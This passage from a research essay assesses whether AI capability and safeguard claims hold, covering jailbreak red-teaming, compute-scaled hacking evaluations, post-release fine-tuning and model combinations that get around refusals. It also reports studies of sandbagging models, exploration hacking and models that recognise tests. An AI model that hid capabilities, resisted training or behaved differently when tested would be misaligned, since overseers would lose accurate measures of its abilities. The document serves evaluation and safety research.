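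The forecast about humans is the least reliable part of the work. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker by a score of 89.8% on the general test, but an exam score probably doesn't measure how good someone is at finding jailbreaks. In their data, attackers' success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics. Davies reports that AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have improved.

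Attackers can also use better models as they become available. Open-weight models are the obvious choice because users can download them and remove their refusals. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Hacking and jailbreaking are different skills, but if they advance together, a closed model would lose its advantage over open-weight models within about half a year of release. A company that keeps selling a model for longer than that can't count on it being more capable than the open-weight models used to attack it.

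Past attacks could also be a poor guide if well-funded groups are saving their best jailbreaks for more capable models, as *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests. The post adds that other people with the necessary skills may not have looked for jailbreaks yet, because current models can't do enough for them.

The post contains no evidence that anyone has stockpiled jailbreaks, and its conclusion depends heavily on how long a jailbreak lasts. It mentions an estimate that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years. If jailbreaks had that half-life, the formula given earlier, with the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, would give a wait of 60/ln 2 − 4.3 months, or almost seven years. Few jailbreaks are likely to last that long, since they have to survive both repairs and replacement of the model. According to the post, the value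 of misuse could also level off or grow faster than the formula assumes.

Developers could check whether attackers are saving their best methods. If they are, unusually strong jailbreaks should appear soon after the release of a model with valuable new abilities, and some should also work on older models. Until someone finds that pattern, possible stockpiling is a reason to widen the margin in a safeguard claim, but only a weak reason to assume the claim is false.

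### Do users outspend red teams?

The third premise in the case for inability claims was that users together spend more effort on attacks than any red team can. Anthropic's demo supports this. In one week, the public spent about 3,700 hours on it, nearly 80% of the estimated total for the two-month bounty. A popular model is available to far more people for much longer. None of these trials measured how much time real attackers spend, but a company's red team probably couldn't match it.

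Total hours are a poor measure of the threat, however. A single AISI expert defeated one leading system in just over seven hours, while the public took about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak in another. The systems and rules differed, so the ratio between those times means little. The two-stage classifier offers a closer comparison, since it withstood everyone in the bounty and then failed against a few experts with better tools. Many more hours from ordinary users might have added less than those experts did.

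This weakens the third premise as an argument against measuring attacker effort, since a developer may not need to test for as many hours as the public spends attacking if its testers are as good as the best attackers. But it doesn't support the claim that nobody can get through. AISI's record already contradicts that claim for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, regardless of how many users those systems had.

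A claim about limited attackers is harder to refute. The novices in the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues could easily spend seven hours and $330, but they lack the expertise and the months of development time behind those figures. Their success may depend mostly on whether someone more skilled publishes or sells a working method, and none of these trials measured how often that happens.

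## How far capability tests fall short

An inability claim depends on *u(w)*, the uplift a model gives, and capability tests can miss some of it. Evaluators have begun to measure this shortfall by testing the same model twice, once in the usual way and once with more computing power, more attempts or some further training. The gaps they have found are large for hacking and small for some other kinds of work. There is too little data on biology to settle on a figure.

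### Longer attempts, higher scores

An AI agent works on a hacking exercise by typing a command, reading the result and trying something else, often hundreds of times. Everything it reads and writes uses tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and testers usually cap the total to control costs. A higher cap used to make little difference, because models tended to get stuck. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

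AISI did this work with Irregular, an AI security company. It raised the cap to 50 million tokens and let the agents replace their older notes with summaries so they wouldn't run out of working memory. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. An attempt at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The novice in the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, enough for about 3,000 average attempts. A tester's usual cap is therefore a poor guide to what even a modest attacker could afford.

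A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gain as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Cyber measurement | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models | about 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | about 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
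| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes (2.5 million) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
| Simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours | no model finishes (under 30 million) | some models finish (30 million or more) |

AISI found that agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, even when counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a dangerous capability. Testers can check for this by counting the failed attempts that ran out of tokens. Government evaluators from the UK, the EU and Australia included that check in a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

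Success on AISI's tasks rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, a budget of 500 million tokens would add another 18 points.

Two studies appear to disagree on whether performance stops improving as models use more tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it compared on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Both could be right if performance on hacking levels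 off at a higher number of tokens than anyone has tested.

### Where more computing helps

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also tested six models on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at the budgets testers typically use with scores at much larger budgets.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
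| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because testers already use large token budgets for them. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger barely changed the scores.

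AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent finds out at once whether it has broken into a practice system, while someone following a laboratory protocol may wait days to learn that a step failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

Even the second figure may be too high for a real user. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, including answers it later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the trials without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. An attacker who can't recognise a correct answer would benefit less from a long run than these scores suggest.

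Multiple attempts also raise the chance of success. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. This figure is more relevant when an attacker can easily retry after a failure and can tell when an attempt has worked. It is less relevant when a single mistake ruins weeks of work.

Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets than older ones did. A safety margin based on last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the testers work just as hard.

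### What companies reported in 2025

Choices like these can change the results that companies publish about their own models. Google DeepMind first scored one of its models at about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score as about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts.

The choice of tester can matter as much. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, so the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so better elicitation may not explain the whole difference.

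An outside critic complained in June 2025 that companies were underestimating their models in this way and rarely explained why their results implied safety. OpenAI's report on its o3 model illustrates the second complaint. The company judged that o3 was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but could not yet do so. On one of the four biology tests it reported, o3 was approaching the highest score the test could usefully measure, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it did not say in the report what results would have led to the opposite one.

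*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked company reports more systematically. It used STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests, to assess the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. The missing items included an example question, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

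The reports predate the checklist, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalizing them. Without the missing details, an outsider can't judge how much higher a model might score with a better tester, and so can't tell whether the margin of safety is large enough. The testing may still have been good, since a company might keep its methods private to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies give the full details to an independent reviewer who can vouch for the work.

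They also found a case in biology where a test's format hid an improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer to pick per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's makers recommend a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, on which o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models, and a reader who saw only its results would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

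Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Tests like these measure knowledge and judgement on paper, so a high score doesn't prove that a novice with the model could do the practical work. But the company can't use these tests to show that the model lacks expert knowledge.

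### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

Some researchers check how well elicitation works by building a model with a known skill, hiding the skill, and seeing whether testers can recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The models' score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

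On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem could also restore performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

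The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed well below its own full ability, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Reinforcement learning, which needs someone to grade answers but not to write them, also recovered much of the hidden skill in many cases.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on locked models of this kind. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found fine-tuning methods generally more effective than giving the model examples in a prompt.

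These models were easy to unlock partly because nobody had tried hard to prevent it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models. One model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task unless it saw a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but two of them had distracting habits such as using double negatives or switching languages.

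The blue team had 160 hours of work to identify the models that were holding back. It tried a wide range of prompts, read transcripts for suspicious mistakes and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy, although Cedar was holding back. The probes had flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them because they also reacted to the double negatives.

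The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It trained Cedar on a single correct answer written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose to at least the level they reached with the password. The team changed its mind about Cedar but still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on those exercises, its success rate rose by about 35 points.

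The blue team failed at lie detection here, but the result is more encouraging for an inability claim. Detection was hard partly because honest models sometimes improved after training too, by 10 points in one case. A developer who wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to know whether the extra points came from deliberate hiding or ordinary under-elicitation, because the higher score is the one to compare with the dangerous level either way.

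Other kinds of training were less reliable. The blue team tried training models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on some locked models in earlier research, but most scores fell and none rose. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its hacking.

### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning can't reward a good answer that the model never tries, so a model can resist training by deliberately avoiding good answers. Jang and colleagues call this "exploration hacking". They trained models to avoid good answers on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models continued to do badly on those tasks throughout reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, but still did well on related tasks.

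Training on a few examples of good work quickly restored the hidden skills. AI monitors could also detect the models from their reasoning or from their actions alone. The researchers had deliberately trained these models to hold back. Some leading models without such training also reasoned about holding back after learning enough about how they were being trained, but they seemed much less inclined to act on such plans.

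In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made the testers' job harder still, with models that report the software flaws that a weaker overseer could find anyway and stay silent about the rest. The most resistant model withstood prompting and short training runs, including runs on examples from a weaker model, but not more training. The researchers had prepared it to resist many of the testers' methods, and they expect that stronger methods might also succeed. Their result suggests that a tester shouldn't treat a short, unsuccessful training run as proof that a model lacks a skill.

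### Recognising a test

In these experiments, researchers decided when the model would hide its skill. A model that hid a skill on its own would have to detect when someone was testing it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The reported score can be read as how often a model rates a test transcript as more test-like than a real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and newer models from each of the three companies did better than older ones.

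Style explains part of this ability. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with other companies' models, and such differences accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this effect. They also asked each model directly, using questions chosen to bring out its best performance, and a model may never make the same judgment unprompted during a task.

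Some models say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a different set of tests and found such remarks extremely rare. The rate depends on the model and the test, and the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found signs of test recognition in the internal activity of all six open-weight models it studied, and what the models represented internally did not always match what they wrote.

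It is much less clear that recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

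That evaluator was testing how the model would choose to behave. Recognition damages tests of this kind most, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well just for the test. In a capability test, recognition matters only if the model also does worse on purpose. Researchers have built models that do this and have shown that ordinary models can often spot a test, but neither finding shows that a released model has hidden a dangerous skill from its testers. For now, test recognition is a reason to add training to a capability test, but only a weak reason to reject a result from a test that already included training.

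### Why good demonstrations are the strongest check

When testers train a model on a demonstration, they adjust its weights until it is likely to give the demonstrated answer. The model cannot influence which answers it learns from, as it could in reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts. One worked example usually contains too little to teach a difficult skill, so if training on one greatly improves the model's performance on new problems, that suggests the model already had the skill.

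Some tests, however, overstate what a model can do. The tests in Taylor and colleagues' contest included noughts and crosses against an opponent that always responded in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. This kind of error is safe for inability claims, because it doesn't lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that a model lacks an ability.

The check fails more seriously when nobody can provide a good demonstration. The blue team got its examples from a stronger model, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger one to use. Human experts can provide the demonstrations until the model surpasses them. Greenblatt and colleagues warned in 2024 that their method might become unreliable at that point, and models may already be near or past it in hacking. Open-ended work, such as a long research project, is hard to demonstrate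 at any level of ability.

A good demonstration of the wrong task may not help either, as Oak's results show. This is a problem for safety cases, because developers test for dangerous abilities with safe proxy tasks. If a model hid its skill only on the dangerous task, training it on the proxy could leave that skill hidden. The proxy would have to resemble the dangerous task closely enough for the training to carry over, and testers would struggle to confirm that it did.

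A model could also do well during training and hold back afterwards. Taylor and colleagues think this is possible and caution that real sandbagging might be harder to remove than the kind they built. When researchers hide a skill with a short period of training, another short period may well bring it back.

Finally, fine-tuning a model on demonstrations doesn't remove the need for large computing budgets in testing. Greenblatt and colleagues note that such fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or supporting software. A tester could also eliminate all sandbagging and still stop the model at 2.5 million tokens when it needs 30 million.

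### How large a margin these gaps demand

A tester who knows where on the curve the original test stopped can use the measurements above to estimate roughly how much the score could rise with better elicitation, and so how wide the safety margin has to be.

| Area | If testing stopped at | Gain to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 2.5 million tokens | at least seven times the time horizon |
| Advanced mathematics and expert questions | the typical budgets | 12 points on average, about 33 to be cautious |
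| Software engineering | 7 to 16 million tokens | about 1 point |
| Medical advice | 16,000 tokens | less than 1 point |
| Biological weapons | any budget | unknown |

The cautious figure for mathematics and expert questions, roughly 33 points, allows for variation in the results by adding twice the reported spread (about 11 points) to the average gain (about 12). These gains came only from larger budgets and repeated answers. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and did not tailor them to each test, so someone who tailored them might gain more. Any gains that become possible only after release, through attackers' own training or later tools, would be additional.

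Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can reliably carry out hacking attacks that take an expert 20 hours. A model with a two-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens seems to have a tenfold margin. At 50 million tokens, its horizon is 14 hours and the margin is only a factor of 1.4. If the horizon kept growing with the budget at the same rate, another tenfold increase in the budget would raise it to about 60 hours, for perhaps $100 an attempt. The growth might stop before then, as MIRI's findings suggest, but the developer would have to show that it does. The cheapest way to show this is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving.

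For the strongest models, even this may not be possible with existing tests. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow hacking tasks, which take people about 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. These results don't show the most the models can do, so a developer has no measured limit to add a margin to. The 14-hour horizon in the example is also partly a projection, because it is longer than any task in the set.

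In biology, by contrast, the stakes are high and there are few measurements. In the nearest available evidence, extra computing brought almost no gain on medical advice but about 12 points on expert questions. The format of the Virology Capabilities Test hid a nine-point difference between two models, which shows that the choice of test can matter as much as the computing budget. Until someone publishes results for biological tasks across a wide range of budgets, a developer's only good basis for choosing a margin is to measure how its own model's score changes with the budget. If the model already matches experts on the test, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, any claim that it can't help has to rest on a harder test or on trials with novices.

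None of these margins accounts for sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do. Cedar hid roughly the difference in capability between a large model and one about a ninth of its size, and a more capable model could hide more. A margin wide enough to cover that would rule out almost every useful model, so a developer has to address sandbagging by training the model on good demonstrations of the task.

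## Whether an inability claim stays true after release

Testers could have found all of those gains on the day of the test. An inability claim can also be true on that day and become false later, even if the developer doesn't change the model. People invent better tools, train the model further, or combine it with newer models and with information it never learned. In the earlier notation, the set *W* of realistic ways of using the model grows over time, so the highest *u(w)* can rise.

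A developer can retest a model hosted on its own servers and withdraw it if the results change, but can't recall a model it has published for download. An inability claim about a downloadable model therefore has to hold for as long as anyone might want to misuse the model.

### Later tools and techniques

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much models had gained from techniques applied after their initial training. These included teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to think step by step, and generating many answers and picking the best. To compare gains on different tests, they expressed each as the increase in training compute that would improve the model equally. If a model trained with an amount of compute *C* does as well with the technique as a model trained with *C′* does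 without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′*/*C*.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 20 times as much training, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. The techniques typically used less than 1%, and some used less than 0.01%. By the paper's figure, the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

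Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. A technique tends to help with a narrow range of tasks, whereas more training helps with most, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't mean the technique improves the model as much as 20 times more training would on other tasks.

Many of these techniques are now standard. Developers teach models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so a competent test already includes the benefit. But performance on hacking still seems to have room to improve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success on hacking exercises rose steadily with the money spent on each one, while on defensive investigations the strongest models came close to their best within about 20 tool uses. An inability claim about hacking can therefore weaken just because computing gets cheaper.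 If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with a fixed budget can use twice as many, which adds about 5.4 percentage points in AISI's illustration.

Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one judged dangerous. This is the same margin of safety, but it now has to cover techniques that nobody has invented. Past gains suggest how large a typical improvement is but don't set an upper limit. Davidson and colleagues also could not say how much the techniques they studied would add when combined.

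### Further training by outsiders

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, which costs less than $36. The agent ran on an open model that is now old, and it got no help from people or stronger models. The researchers tried giving it more attempts, lengthening each attempt, revising its instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes and reorganising its supporting software. They call the range of abilities within an attacker's reach a "bubble" of risk around the model.

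On 36 exercises from a contest for high-school students, the original agent succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt. The best method, revising the instructions between attempts, raised this to at least 81%, though part of the gain comes from allowing several attempts. An attacker can retry freely when studying a copy of a program at home, but not against a live system that locks accounts after a few failures. Training the agent on 33 of its own successful runs also improved its results on new exercises, but this tends to need more computing than a small budget allows.

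All five methods use only the model itself, so a developer could try them before release. The results are therefore better evidence of under-elicitation than of inability claims becoming false over time. But they make it harder for a developer to call such improvements unforeseeable, which could matter in court. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that US negligence liability depends partly on whether a risk was foreseeable.

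OpenAI simulated a much richer attacker before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The simulated attacker had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, which did not make it less capable. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from each field.

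The training worked much better in biology than in hacking:

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had a web browser | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Worse than or equal to o3 on every test |
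| What still held the model back | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | General weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time and giving up too early |

OpenAI's safety group concluded that the trained model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model reaches the biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

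This is a strict inability claim because OpenAI removed the refusals, trained the model as an attacker might, and meant the conclusion to hold for a model anyone could download. But the margin in biology was thin. OpenAI had judged o3 to be "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help, and the trained model matched o3 on the outside tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their supporting software simple. They also did not try to teach the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. A later attacker could do better on all three. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of open models, each slightly better than the last, could pass the dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

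The small gain in hacking also may not apply to other models or larger training runs. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the company's earlier open model, Kimi K3, with much more computing spent on later training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

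Before that training, a developer could truthfully have reported that K3 failed most of these tasks. Within months, further training nearly tripled its score. Moonshot has far more expertise than most attackers, and it didn't disclose how much computing power it used. But an attacker doesn't need to do the training if a company will do it for ordinary commercial reasons and publish the result.

### Other models and outside information

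Tests usually examine one model at a time, but attackers can use several. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied adversaries who divide a task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. They give the strong model the difficult parts that look innocent and the weak model the easy parts that are openly malicious. The combination produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code, explicit images and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that a model that never produces a malicious answer can still contribute to misuse.

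This threatens safeguard claims more directly than inability claims, because a tester who has removed the strong model's refusals will already have seen it do both parts of the task. Combining models threatens an inability claim when the models lack different skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project needs two skills. One model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. If the two steps are independent, either model alone completes the project 9% of the time, but a user who gives each model the step it is better at completes it 81% of the time. Each developer could correctly show that their own model, used alone, fails 91% of the time.

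An inability claim should therefore cover use alongside other models. Testers can try this with models that already exist, but not with models that have yet to be released. Even in OpenAI's worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues did not combine gpt-oss with other models, though they list this among the methods that might have raised its performance. They used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from a closed model by splitting up harmful requests, but they only compared its scores with those of gpt-oss.

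Training an older model on a newer model's outputs can also improve it. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 from training a small model on a larger model's explanations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improving K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If companies can do this, the abilities of a closed model may spread to open models whose developers never tested for them.

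New models can also make an old inability claim true again, by raising people's chance of success without the old model. The following numbers are invented:

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| After better supporting software appears | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| After a stronger open model appears | 20% | 20% | none |

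If the developer's limit is two points, the claim is true at first, then false, then true again, but by the end attackers succeed twice as often as at the start. Hacking may soon reach the situation in the last row, since AISI estimated that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in that area.

### Keeping a model ignorant

Some developers try to create an inability on purpose. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model, like the restaurant's first chatbot, never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then selected which of these to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers measured the effect with biology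 questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models that had learned the material and then been trained with "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic.

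| Test | Filtering before training | Circuit breaking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Knowledge stays missing | Knowledge soon returns |
| Further training on relevant text | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Much less resistance |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Model uses the passage | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Relevant training and a passage together | Fails | Fails |

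Other methods of removing knowledge after training have a similar record. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo these methods within several hundred training steps. They cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. This would explain why training on text unrelated to the missing subject can bring the knowledge back.

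The filtered models withstood training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the earlier methods could resist. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $150 at the hourly price in the Princeton study. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The researchers who made the harmless substitute spent more than $200,000 on its documents and questions, and truly dangerous material might take much more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how the effort put into such material relates to the ability it restores.

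The other weakness is that information removed from the training data may still be available elsewhere. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper, treats the absence of harmful knowledge as one of two basic defences, alongside reliable refusal. A reader replied that the same knowledge would remain on the public internet, where an AI agent could look it up. The filtered models' success with passages in the prompt partly supports this objection. However, O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the passage could answer them easily. The model therefore provided no uplift, because its user could have answered them without it.

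A leading model might do much more with the same sources. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once. A model that can combine dozens of papers into advice a novice could never have assembled would provide uplift, even if it had learned none of the facts in training. The *Deep Ignorance* models were too small and weak to test this. Researchers need to repeat the experiment with a capable model and compare novices who have the model and the documents with novices who have only the documents.

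Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Half of a large collection of biology texts may still cover nearly everything the full collection does.

### Moonshot's partial cut

Moonshot did not release the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5% on the hacking test. The company also trained a version without security-related data, keeping the general coding tasks, and that version solved 81% of the test. Moonshot said in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

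The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3, so most of that improvement did not depend on the material Moonshot removed. One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding mistakes in it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, a description that fits some facts about viruses much better than it fits hacking. Another possible reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so cuts to the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned.

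A model that scores 81% can't be described as unable to exploit software flaws. Moonshot instead argues about uplift. Maier reports that the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison is weak because closed models come with safeguards. When the UK and US governments tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to NIST, the US standards agency. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's defences may gain a lot from an open model that is somewhat less skilled.

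A comparison with other open models helps Moonshot more. DeepSeek's own figure for its open model V4.1-Flash on the same test is 85.7%, as Constantin reports. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version falls short of it, so the cut kept the release from raising the best open model's score on this test. That may not last, because anyone can train the released model further, and the comparison doesn't show how much training it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

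### When engineered inability counts

An engineered inability is easier to undo than one that comes from general weakness. GPT-2 lacks dangerous knowledge, but it also lacks the reasoning needed to use it, so an attacker would have to improve nearly everything about the model. A leading model trained on filtered data may lack only the filtered material. An attacker knows roughly what is missing, and the model can already reason well enough to use it once it is supplied.

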